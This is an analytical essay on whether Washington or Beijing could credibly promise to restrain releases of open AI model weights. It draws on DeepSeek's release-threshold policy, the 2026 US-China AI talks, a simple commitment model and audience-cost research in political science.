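# Whose promise to restrain AI weight releases is more believable, Washington's or Beijing's

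## The promise and why it is hard to believe

The United States and China could each promise the other to stop their own developers from publishing the weights of AI models above some agreed level. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. Once they are published, anyone with the right hardware can run and alter the model. As far as published accounts of their talks show, neither government had made such a promise by early December 2026. But the two presidents had begun to discuss AI risk when they met, and Chinese regulators and at least one Chinese company had started to write down where a limit might lie. Whether either government could rely on the other's promise depends largely on political institutions, and political scientists have studied versions of this question for decades in trade, debt and arms control.

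### Open weights and release thresholds

A company that keeps its weights private sells access to the model through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the company's servers). Everything a user does passes through machines the company controls, so it can refuse a request, close an account, repair the model or withdraw it. A company that publishes the weights gives up these powers. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and use it however they like, including for cyberattacks.

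Publication is also final. The developer can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to delete theirs, but it has no list of the people who have already downloaded the file and cannot remove it from their computers. Those people can retrain the model to remove its refusals and share the altered version. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for open-weight models, acknowledged the loss of control in a risk policy that it posted on the evening of 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), the policy states that a developer's control falls sharply once the parameters are public, because the online service's safeguards do not come with the file. By the next day the policy had vanished from DeepSeek's website, but Guancha's reporters could still describe it from copies that users had saved, much as withdrawn weights would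 remain available from people who had downloaded them.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's open model against organisations in 14 countries. Hackers like open models because they can run them locally and change their settings. But hackers can misuse hosted services too, so this finding doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without open weights. A government that restricts releases also gives up some of the real benefits of openness, which DeepSeek lists in its policy: outside researchers can inspect the model, users can keep their data on their own machines, and nobody has to depend on a single supplier.

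A release threshold is the line above which a developer may not publish weights without permission. It can be based on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), size (the number of parameters) or measured capability. China's draft export rules use all three as alternatives: 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or "world-leading" ability, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The choice matters for an agreement between rivals because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but outsiders have to estimate its training compute. Capability is closest to what people worry about, but measuring it depends on tests that two governments can disagree about.

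DeepSeek's policy shows what a capability threshold looks like in practice. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company rates a model separately in each area. There are three levels:

- L1: the model performs below the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after routine evaluation.
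- L2: the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier. DeepSeek must first carry out further risk analysis, mitigation and approval.
- L3: the model matches or exceeds the frontier reference model. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin below its red lines.

The levels are relative. If an American company published a stronger open model tomorrow, the strongest open-weight reference would rise, and a DeepSeek model at L2 today could drop to L1 without any change in what it can do. Under a bilateral agreement with a relative threshold, one side's breach would likewise loosen the limit on the other. The policy is also a company's rule for itself, and the record of the safety margin is internal, so Washington has no way to check compliance and nobody in Beijing to hold responsible.

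### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by early December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials planned the first session for mid-September under US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described it as the first official bilateral meeting solely on AI since Trump returned to office.

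Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the main texts. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a White House fact sheet that established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for the two sides "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two sides also agreed on a communication channel for incidents, though the fact sheet does not define an incident, and set the next exchange for November at the latest. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), has the same content but uses the ordinary term, artificial intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as bringing no major breakthroughs but reported that analysts valued the working groups it set up.

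Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A promise to restrain weight releases would be such a guardrail, and a foreign government would be entitled to complain if Washington broke it.

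At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne carried his remarks in a Reuters story, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but that site is an aggregator, and the phrase appears in neither Bessent's remarks as Reuters reported them nor the Global Times report. A fourth meeting was due at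 the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Nothing in these accounts concerns the publication of weights. Bessent came closest in a speech in New York on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A government could share all its testing methods and still let its developers publish whatever weights they liked.

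Even the modest items on the list depend on private companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. A limit on releases would need the same kind of domestic rules as incident reporting. It would also ask much more of the companies, because reporting an incident causes a company some embarrassment, while withholding a model can deprive it of its way of winning users.

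### Credible commitment

A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe that the promiser will keep it when the time comes, because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be hard. Sincerity at signing isn't enough, because the pressure to break the promise may come later. Suppose both governments sincerely prefer a world in which nobody publishes the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, and they sign an agreement. Eighteen months later, a developer in one of the countries has finished such a model. Its rivals are gaining customers, its engineers insist that the danger is exaggerated, and the official who must block the release works for a president who wants the company's goodwill for other purposes.

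Credibility is different from verification and enforcement, though the three are easy to confuse. Verification means finding out whether a party has kept its promise, and enforcement means penalizing a party that hasn't. Either can make a promise more credible, but a government that doesn't want to release anything can make a believable promise without inspectors. If a government badly wants to release a model and fears no consequences, its promise isn't believable, even if the whole world would see the breach within an hour.

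Nobody needs satellites or inspectors to detect a weight release, because publishing a model means putting the file where strangers can get it. The parties would argue about whether the model was above the threshold. They could settle that quickly if the threshold were based on parameters. If it were based on compute or capability, the accused government could say that its developer had used less compute than the other government estimated, or that the tests were unfair. Violations of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be harder to detect, because a foreign observer can hardly tell whether a human approved a strike. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that understanding will work.

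Enforcing this promise is harder than verifying it. No court has the authority to order the United States or China to comply, and an order would not bring back weights already released. The injured government can end the agreement, release its own models or retaliate in another field such as trade. Domestic actors may also punish their own government, if they care. These are the only penalties available, and the model below includes each of them.

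### A state that promises what companies will do

Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and their American counterparts usually train the models and publish the weights, so a government's promise to restrain releases is a promise about what those companies will do. It can fail in two ways, and the standard terms for them come from the political scientist Robert Putnam's "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988). Putnam pictured a leader bargaining at two tables at once, one with a foreign counterpart and the other with the domestic groups whose consent the deal needs. Voluntary defection is a deliberate breach by a government that could comply. Involuntary defection occurs when the leader means to comply but can't, because the deal fails at the domestic table.

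Putnam was thinking of failed ratification. His idea applies more broadly to a weight agreement, because domestic bargaining would continue after ratification, every time a developer finished a model. A court might strike down the order that forbids publication. A company might publish before the regulator has classified the model, or move the work to a subsidiary abroad. A thief or a disgruntled employee might post the weights, and the agreement would have to specify whether that counts as a breach.

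Whether a government allowed a release or couldn't stop it, the damage is about the same, because the same file is on the internet. But the difference matters a great deal for deciding how to respond. The injured government can't easily tell which happened, so a cheating government can allow a release and blame the judge or the company. How well this excuse works depends on how much control the government is known to have. If everyone believes it can stop any company it wants to, the excuse will be hard to make, and the other side will read each release as a choice.

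Companies also restrain themselves without any promise, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. A promise is tested only when someone in the country that made it wants to break it. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. They connect these steps with signals from the Chinese government, including the draft export ban, but commercial caution could produce much the same conduct. If a release promise had been in force in November 2026, Washington might have counted Alibaba's decision as compliance, although the company might have done the same anyway.

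### When a government keeps its promise

A small model makes the conditions clearer. A government has promised to hold back releases, and a developer now wants to publish. Allowing the release brings a one-time gain, t, which might be market share, prestige, influence over the countries that adopt the model, or the end of a quarrel with a powerful company. If the government refuses, cooperation continues, and each later period of it is worth v, which consists mainly of the other side's own restraint. If the government allows the release, the other side sees it and cooperation ends for good. The government also suffers a domestic penalty, a, which political scientists call an audience cost when it falls on a leader for saying one thing abroad and then doing another.

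Future benefits count for less than present ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures by how much: with δ = 0.9, a benefit next period is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit now. The agreement may also collapse for reasons that have nothing to do with this breach, such as a new president, a crisis over Taiwan or a change of line in Beijing. Let s be the chance that it survives each period. Cooperation in the next period is then worth v·δs today, in the one after that v·(δs)², and so on. The terms add up to v·δs/(1−δs), and the government keeps its promise if

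a + v·δs/(1−δs) ≥ t.

The left side is what the government loses by breaking the promise, and the right side is what it gains. To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let t = 10, v = 2 and δ = 0.9.

| Chance that the agreement survives each period (s) | Present value of future cooperation | Domestic cost (a) needed to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | none |
| 0.95 | 11.8 | none |
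| 0.9 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

If the agreement is sure to last, future cooperation is worth 18, well above the 10 the government would gain by breaking its promise, so it keeps its word even if nobody at home cares. If the agreement has a 0.8 chance of surviving each period, future cooperation is worth only about 5.1, and the government keeps its word only if breaking it would bring a domestic penalty of at least about 4.9. Without any domestic penalty, the break-even chance of survival is about 0.93 per period. If a period is a year, an agreement at that break-even point has about a one in four chance of being ended by outside events within four years, the length of an American presidential term.

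So expecting the deal to collapse can be enough to cause its collapse. A government that thinks the deal will probably be dead in two years has little reason to forgo a gain today, even if it accepts the terms. The two promises also depend on each other. Most of v is the other side's restraint, so a government that doubts the other's promise should put a lower value on v, which weakens its own promise.

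The temptation t can also vary. If it doubles to 20, because the model is unusually good or the company unusually well connected, even an agreement that is certain to last needs a domestic cost of at least 2 to hold. And t probably differs between the two countries. Webster describes closed American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic among others, as facing cheaper competition from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models customers can host and customise themselves. He also quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi called to "encourage open source and openness" but also demanded security and controllability. A limit on releases would therefore restrict how Chinese companies compete, but barely affect OpenAI's and Anthropic's main business. On this ground alone, an American promise looks easier to keep, but it is also worth less to Beijing because it would mostly rule out things that those companies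 weren't doing. The comparison would change if Washington came to see open American models as its best way to counter Chinese ones.

In the model, the other side always notices a breach and responds by ending cooperation. If it does so only with probability p, the condition becomes p × (a + v·δs/(1−δs)) ≥ t. With a survival chance of 1 and no domestic cost, p must then be at least 10/18, or about 56 per cent. Detection is nearly certain for a public release, so the doubt is about the response, and the events of November 2026 give some reason for it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, as Global Times reports. Xi still received Trump in Shenzhen three days later. A relationship that survives such disputes has a higher s but a lower p, because a government that expects the other to carry on after a breach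 has less to fear from committing one.

### When the other side should believe it

The government that receives the promise has a different calculation to make. Say that a kept promise gains it g and a broken one costs it L, both measured against having no agreement. If the chance of compliance is q, the expected result of accepting is q·g − (1−q)·L. This is positive only when

q > L/(L+g).

When the possible loss from trusting a promise equals the possible gain, the promise is worth trusting if it is slightly more likely to be kept than broken. As the loss grows relative to the gain, the required confidence approaches certainty.

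L should include only the extra loss from having relied on the promise. It should exclude damage that would have happened anyway, since without an agreement the other country's developers might still have published the same model. The extra loss consists of the users that one's own developers gave up while they held back, and the defences that officials postponed because they thought the threat was under control. This is still a serious loss, because a hospital network that put off hardening its systems for two years, for example, can't recover that time.

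Irreversibility raises L because the loss continues over time. When one side breaks a tariff agreement, the other restores its own tariff, and either can return to the old terms next year, so the damage is roughly one period's worth. A released model keeps doing damage in every later period. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the injured side loses 2 per period from a breach, that a kept promise is worth 5 in all, and that δ is 0.9. If the injured side can undo the breach after one period, L is 2 and the required confidence is 2/7, about 29 per cent. If the same loss of 2 recurs every period for ever, L is 2/(1−0.9) = 20, and the required confidence is 20/25, or 80 per cent.

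Real weights probably fall somewhere in between, because a released model does less damage as better models appear and defenders patch what it could exploit. If the damage shrinks by 30 per cent each period, L comes to about 5.4 and the required confidence to about 52 per cent. How fast the damage fades depends on its kind. A commercial advantage from last year's model disappears quickly, but help with a biological weapon may not fade much, since the pathogen will be as dangerous in five years as it is now. A government that worries mainly about competition therefore needs less confidence in the same promise than one that worries mainly about weapons.

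The chance of compliance has to account for both of Putnam's kinds of defection, because a government keeps its promise only if it remains willing and can make its companies comply. Suppose Washington thought Beijing was 90 per cent likely to stay willing and, given that, 85 per cent likely to be able. Each number is above the 80 per cent threshold in the example, but the chance of both is 76.5 per cent, which is below it. The same calculation applies when Beijing judges Washington's promise, though the weaker factor may differ between the two countries. One government might find it hard to back out of its promise but lose in court when it tries to enforce it. Another might be able to stop any company within a day but abandon the promise just as easily.

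The temptation and the value of cooperation depend mostly on technology and on the state of the rivalry. The rest depends on how each country is governed. The first question is who in Washington or Beijing would punish a leader for allowing a release that he had promised a foreign rival to prevent, and whether those people would be paying attention to something as obscure as model weights. The second is whether the law lets the government stop a developer that is determined to publish, and whether it also binds the government itself, so that officials could not exempt a favoured company. The third is how quickly the same leader, or the next one, could undo the rule that carried out the promise.

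## Would anyone at home punish a broken promise?

In the model, a government tempted to allow a release might still keep its promise if it would be punished at home for breaking it. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether such punishment happens and which leaders have to fear it. Most of their evidence concerns threats of war, and only some of it applies to a promise about AI weights.

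### Fearon's argument

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down pays an audience cost, and the cost rises as the public confrontation goes on. The argument has four steps:

1. A leader commits himself in public, so people at home know what he said.
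2. If he then retreats, they punish him more than they would have if he had never spoken.
3. Democratic leaders face stronger audiences than authoritarian ones.
4. Foreign governments know this, so they find a democracy's signals more believable.

An example with invented numbers shows how the second step works. Suppose a leader would lose 5 by fighting over an island and 3 by giving it up quietly, so he prefers to give it up. If he has publicly threatened to fight, and retreat now adds an audience cost of 4, he would lose 7 by giving up the island and would rather fight. A second leader, who would lose 10 by fighting, would still retreat after making the threat but would lose 7 instead of 3, so he has good reason not to make it. Threats therefore come more often from leaders who mean them, which is how governments in Fearon's model learn each other's true preferences. In the model, relative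 military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun, and the side with the stronger audience is always less likely to do so.

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) points out that other scholars later applied the idea to international negotiations on many subjects. If a government promised to restrain weight releases, the penalty could give an honest government another reason to resist temptation later, and it might deter a dishonest one from promising at all. To deter the dishonest government, the penalty has to be large enough. If its developers won't finish a dangerous model until next year, it gives up nothing by promising restraint now, and meanwhile it benefits from the other side's restraint, which was worth 2 per period in the earlier example. Leaving discounting aside, an audience cost below 2 wouldn't stop it from making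 a promise it intended to break.

### Audiences without elections

The third step has fared worst. Fearon himself counted kings, rival ministers and politburos among the audiences that had punished leaders. "Autocratic Audience Costs" (2008), by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, builds on this, accepting the mechanism but denying that it requires elections. On her account, it requires a domestic group with the means and the incentive to act together against the leader. Its members must think worse of a leader who makes a threat and retreats than of one who concedes without threatening, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is at risk. Weeks saw no reason why a politburo should care less than voters about its country's credibility or its leader's competence. The mechanism doesn't require a free press either, because a leader can hardly hide a retreat from the people who run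 the government with him.

Officials find it hard to act together against a leader. One who moves against him succeeds only if enough colleagues join in, and otherwise may lose his job or his life. He needs to know what they think, but asking them is dangerous when the leader controls the secret police. Nikita Khrushchev had no police of his own to warn him in 1964, when plotters removed him as Soviet leader after securing the support of the KGB, the security service, and majorities in the leading party bodies. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards, so they had little to fear from his fall. Foreigners could see that he was vulnerable, since London newspapers had reported on his troubles before and after the Cuban missile crisis. By contrast, Kim Il Sung of North Korea once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and gave high office to relatives, and foreigners had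 no reason to think that his colleagues could punish him.

Weeks tested the argument on disputes between 1946 and 1999 in which one state threatened or used force against another. She measured how often the target replied with military action, reasoning that a target is less likely to resist a challenger it believes. After controls for power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute, the predicted probability of resistance was about 0.27 for challenges from democracies and about the same for those from single-party regimes. It was about 0.37 for military regimes, 0.44 for new democracies and 0.48 for personalist dictatorships, where one man controls the security services and appointments. The margins of error are wide. Of the autocratic types, only personalist regimes and those in political transition differed from democracies at the usual level of confidence. The results held when she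 left out countries with many conflicts, including the United States and China.

If Weeks is right, being a democracy gives Washington no automatic advantage over Beijing, and the comparison depends on what kind of autocracy China is. Weeks sorted autocracies using a classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In a single-party regime, the party has some influence over policy, controls most access to government jobs and has working local organisations, all of which is true of the Chinese Communist Party. The criteria for a personalist regime include whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus and whether high office depends on his favour. China meets these criteria much more fully under Xi Jinping than it did under his two predecessors. Xi heads the party, the state and the commission that commands the armed forces. The legislature abolished the presidential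 term limit in 2018, and in 2022 he began a third term as party leader with a top committee made up largely of his allies.

Weeks placed hybrids of the two types in the personalist group. By that rule, Xi's China would probably belong with the regimes whose threats met the most resistance, even though its party organisation is as strong as ever. A looser reading would put it somewhere between the groups. In either case, American officials struggle to tell whether anyone in Beijing could hold Xi to account, and by Weeks's argument, a penalty that foreigners can't see doesn't make a promise more credible.

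Jessica Chen Weiss studied street protesters, rather than the politburo, as the audience that could punish a government for backing down. In "Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China" (2013), she argued that an authoritarian government takes a risk when it tolerates protests against a foreign country, because the protesters may turn on the government if it concedes to that country. Tolerating protest therefore signals resolve, and suppressing it signals a wish to calm things down. Beijing let students demonstrate after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but kept them off the streets after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in 2001. Weiss shows how the two decisions affected American judgements of Beijing's resolve.

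This mechanism makes it politically damaging for Beijing to look weak towards the United States, which does little to make a promise of restraint believable. Chinese nationalists are unlikely to protest if DeepSeek publishes a model that Xi had promised Trump to hold back. If they noticed at all, they would more likely be angry about the promise. Weiss's argument about suppression may be more useful. If Beijing publicly stopped a popular Chinese company from releasing a model that its users were waiting for, it would be accepting some anger at home to keep the agreement, and Washington could learn something about its commitment from that.

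### What people say they would punish

Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises because leaders try to avoid the crises that would hurt them. Researchers have therefore described different versions of a hypothetical crisis to randomly assigned groups of people and compared their answers. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) reports the first such experiments, on American respondents. In the scenario, one country invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says that the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, he threatens to send troops and then doesn't. The United States stays out in both versions, so any difference in approval comes from the threat.

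The empty threat lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points, according to Levy and colleagues, who later built on the design. They add that 72 per cent of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's saying one thing and doing another. The share falls to 61 per cent when those who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation are excluded. Tomz found the effect throughout the population and under varied circumstances. It grew with the level of escalation and was strongest among politically active citizens, who have the most influence over policy.

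Later experiments made the penalty look easier to avoid. "When Backing Down Is the Right Decision" (2012), by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, tested a scenario in which a president makes a threat, then backs down, telling the country that he has new information and that military experts agree the United States should stay out. Levy and colleagues report that 39 per cent approved of this president, against 33 per cent for one who never got involved. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it favoured the president who backed down, so a plausible excuse was enough to remove the penalty.

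Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, point out that people might disapprove of a president who threatens war and then retreats either because he broke his word or because he made the threat at all, which they call a belligerence cost. Comparing him only with a president who stayed out mixes the two. Their experiment separates them, and they conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that how audience costs work varies considerably with a leader's constituency, so a president needs to know what his own supporters think more than what the average citizen thinks. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) raises a related objection, that the scenarios in earlier surveys mixed different reasons for disapproval, including doubts about the leader's competence.

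Chinese respondents react in much the same way. In "Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises" (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China and found that people disapproved when their government did nothing after explicitly threatening to use force. But respondents approved of vague threats even when nothing came of them. They also thought better of restraint when the government presented it as preparation for later success. Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen (2021) also found that Chinese citizens disapproved of backing down, and connected this with concern for the country's international reputation. In "Can China Back Down?" (2017/18), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways of softening the reaction to a retreat in a territorial dispute. Some worked, such as an appeal to China's identity as a peaceful country.

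So the second step of Fearon's argument has support in both countries. The Chinese results need more caution, because respondents who live under censorship may not say what they think of their leaders, and because disapproval in a survey isn't punishment. An American who disapproves can vote against the president's party, while a Chinese citizen can complain online until the censors delete the post. That citizen's opinion matters to Xi only if it threatens public order or gives a rival within the party something to use. All three Chinese studies tested reactions to threats or retreats in disputes with foreigners, not to Beijing breaking a promise to the United States to hold back.

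### The record of real crises

Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in actual crises mostly found little evidence of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in "The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" (2011), examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which the mechanism had much effect. They give four reasons. Leaders think it imprudent to make threats that commit them unambiguously. The public cares more about the substance of a policy than about consistency. It also cares about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat. And authoritarian governments that receive threats don't reason about democratic audiences in the way the theory requires. In the few cases where domestic punishment played a secondary part, the public was already hawkish before anyone made a threat.

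Marc Trachtenberg's "Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis" (2012) reached a similar conclusion after examining about a dozen crises between great powers, finding little evidence that audience costs had been decisive in any of them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, in "The Illusion of Democratic Credibility" (2012), challenged the statistical evidence. The usual datasets contained few cases in which a democracy actually made a threat and it succeeded. They also recorded whether the target fought back, which is a poor guide to whether it met the challenger's demands. In a new dataset limited to explicit demands backed by the threat of force, democracies were no more successful than other states. The criticism of the outcome measure also applies to Weeks's figures, since she used military resistance by the target. If the measure is bad, her figures can't show whether single-party regimes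 are as credible as democracies or less credible.

Gibler and Hutchison (2011) offer another explanation for the apparent advantage of democracies in the older studies. Democracies rarely have disputes over territory, the kind most likely to lead to war, so their leaders can pick the crises in which they take a public stand. If studies ignore this, their results may reflect easier disputes rather than democratic institutions. With AI, neither government would get to choose an easy case, because its promise would be tested by the models it most wanted to release.

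Defenders of the theory reply that the historical record is misleading. A leader who expects a heavy penalty will either avoid the threat or carry it out, so heavy penalties seldom appear in the record. Levy and colleagues cite Kenneth Schultz for this point. But the absence of punishment then counts as evidence for the theory, which makes it hard to refute by reading history. Slantchev's *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012) replied to Trachtenberg's essay in the journal that had published it, and a longer version discussed particular crises, including Fashoda, the Anglo-French confrontation in Sudan in 1898.

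*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) tries to avoid the problem by using a game-theoretic model of how countries start disputes, escalate and back down. For 125 countries, it estimates the audience costs that make the model's predictions best match the disputes that occurred. This method doesn't require observing a leader being punished or using democracy as a proxy for audience costs. In the results, higher audience costs lead a country to start more disputes, because it can stand firm and expects its opponent to give way. The accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the model describes real disputes.

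*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* also argues that a country may accept a large audience cost for backing down today if it expects the resulting peace to last, but would be less willing to do so for a peace it thought temporary. A leader who faces criticism at home for restraining his country's companies must likewise judge how long the agreement will last.

The evidence supports a modest version of the theory. People in both countries dislike empty threats in surveys, but it's much less clear that this dislike decides what leaders do, or that foreign governments count on it. Snyder and Borghard's fourth reason is a particular problem for an American promise, because Beijing would have to believe in the penalty. If Chinese officials don't think American voters would punish a president over model weights, the penalty might make him keep his promise without reassuring them.

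### From threats to promises of restraint

A promise to restrain weight releases is a commitment not to act. If people punish inconsistency itself, they should punish a leader who breaks such a commitment. Levy and colleagues tested whether they do. Between June and August 2014 they recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The respondents were better educated than Americans in general and younger, with 86 per cent under 44, compared with 44 per cent of adults nationally. All respondents read about a foreign country that invades its neighbour. The US president either threatened to intervene or said that the United States would stay out, and then either sent troops or didn't. When the president changed course, some respondents also read that he had received new information and that military experts agreed with him.

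The table shows the share of each group that approved of how the president handled the situation.

| What the president said first | He did what he said | He did the opposite | He did the opposite, citing new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States will intervene if the attack continues | 53% | 29% | 65% |
| The United States will stay out | 51% | 41% | 51% |

To isolate the effect of inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compare presidents who ended up with the same policy. A president who stayed out after threatening force was 22 points less popular than one who stayed out as promised. A president who used force after promising to stay out was 12 points less popular than one who used it as threatened. The difference between the two penalties is statistically significant. So people punish a leader who breaks a promise of restraint, but only about half as much as one who doesn't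 carry out a threat.

The bottom row of the table shows that if a president has already made a promise and breaks it without saying why, he loses 10 points compared with keeping it. He loses none if he cites new information. A president who has made a threat loses 24 points by not carrying it out, but gains 12 if he has an excuse. In both cases he is penalized only if he can't give a good reason. A follow-up survey tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more.

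They also asked why people disapproved. A broken threat raised the share who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points, but a broken promise to stay out raised it by only 8. The two were much closer on credibility. Each led to a rise of more than 30 points in the share who thought other countries would be less likely to believe future American threats and promises. Respondents saw that breaking the promise would damage the country's credibility abroad, but most of that concern didn't lead them to disapprove of the president.

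One explanation the researchers offer for why people would punish a broken promise of restraint less is that they assumed the president had learned something new. Respondents who had read nothing about new information were 8 points more likely to believe he had received some when he broke a promise to stay out than when he failed to carry out a threat. Another explanation is that people may have understood the promise to mean that the United States would stay out for now, so sending troops later wouldn't clearly break it. Unlike a threat, which specifies what will trigger the response, the promise in the experiment had no such conditions, so it was harder to tell when the president had broken it.

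Stephen Chaudoin's "Promises or Policies?" (2014) looked at trade agreements instead of military crises. Its survey experiment varied whether a protectionist measure broke an international agreement. People who already had firm views on trade judged the measure by those views, and the agreement made little difference to them, while people without firm views reacted more to the breach. Few people have firm views on model weights, so much of the public might object to a broken promise about them, but people who don't care about a policy rarely follow the news about it, write to their representatives or change their vote because of it. The groups with the time and motive to organise would mostly have made up their minds about open models before anyone signed an agreement, and people like that reacted least to the breach in Chaudoin's experiment.

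### A release above the threshold

If an American company published a model above the agreed threshold and the president let it happen, the penalty would probably be smaller than the 10 points in the experiment. The survey told every respondent what the president had promised, but a president's promise to Xi might reach the public as one line in a joint statement. Americans learned of the Shenzhen understanding about humans and military decisions mainly through a television interview with the Treasury secretary, and most people who never heard of it would not notice if the government ignored it.

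The president could also present the breach as involuntary. Sending troops into a war is his own act, but here a company would have posted a file and officials would have failed to stop it. Under a capability threshold, he could also cite new information, because a fresh evaluation can come out lower than the last one. He could then announce that experts had examined the model and found it safe to release, which is close to the wording that removed the whole penalty in the experiment. A threshold based on the number of parameters would make that excuse harder to use.

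The promise to stay out in the experiment was also addressed at least as much to Americans as to a foreign government. A promise to restrain AI weight releases would be made to China, and some Americans would be glad to see it broken. Kertzer and Brutger show that people may dislike a threat itself as well as the failure to carry it out, and they could react similarly to this promise. A voter who opposes promising Xi anything will disapprove when the president makes the promise and may approve when he breaks it. If most of the president's own supporters think this way, breaking the promise could make him more popular with the people he most needs.

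Nobody appears to have polled either public on whether they would punish a leader for breaking a promise about weights, so the likely reactions have to be inferred from each group's interests. In the United States, the objectors would include AI safety and biosecurity researchers, people who defend hospitals and banks against hackers, and members of Congress looking for evidence that the president is careless. Companies that sell access to closed models would dislike a strong free competitor, whatever they thought of the agreement. Most of these people would object to the release even without a promise, so only the extra anger at the broken promise is an audience cost. Their opposition to the release itself lowers what the government gains from it, t in the model, and gives the president a reason to block some releases with or without an agreement.

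The release would win praise from start-ups that build on free models, university researchers who can't afford to train large models, and officials who want American open models to replace Chinese ones abroad. Some China hawks would welcome the end of a constraint that Beijing had wanted, but others would rather the company had kept its weights private, because Chinese engineers could download the model too.

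The electoral calendar weakens the penalty further. In early December 2026, the midterms had just passed, and Trump couldn't run for president again. Disapproval could still hurt him in dealings with Congress, or his party in 2028, but a president facing re-election would have had more to lose.

In China, people who use and build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models would welcome a stronger one, and many others would be proud of a Chinese model that matched the best American ones. The most likely objectors are security officials and the regulators who drafted the export limits. They might argue against the release beforehand, but once Xi had approved it they could not safely object in public. The authorities could also hide the inconsistency from the public by keeping the original promise out of the domestic news, though senior officials would still know what Xi had promised. Their reaction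 would probably depend on the consequences. They might see the breach as clever if it brought no American response. If Washington responded with much tighter limits on chips, any officials in a position to do so could blame Xi for a bad bargain.

On this evidence the penalty is small in both countries, and probably smaller in China. The United States has a slight advantage because its press would report the breach and its opposition party would gain by publicizing it. In the model, when the agreement had a 0.8 chance of surviving each period, the penalty had to outweigh roughly half of what a government might gain from a major release. A 10-point fall in approval that disappears when the president gives a reason is unlikely to do that.

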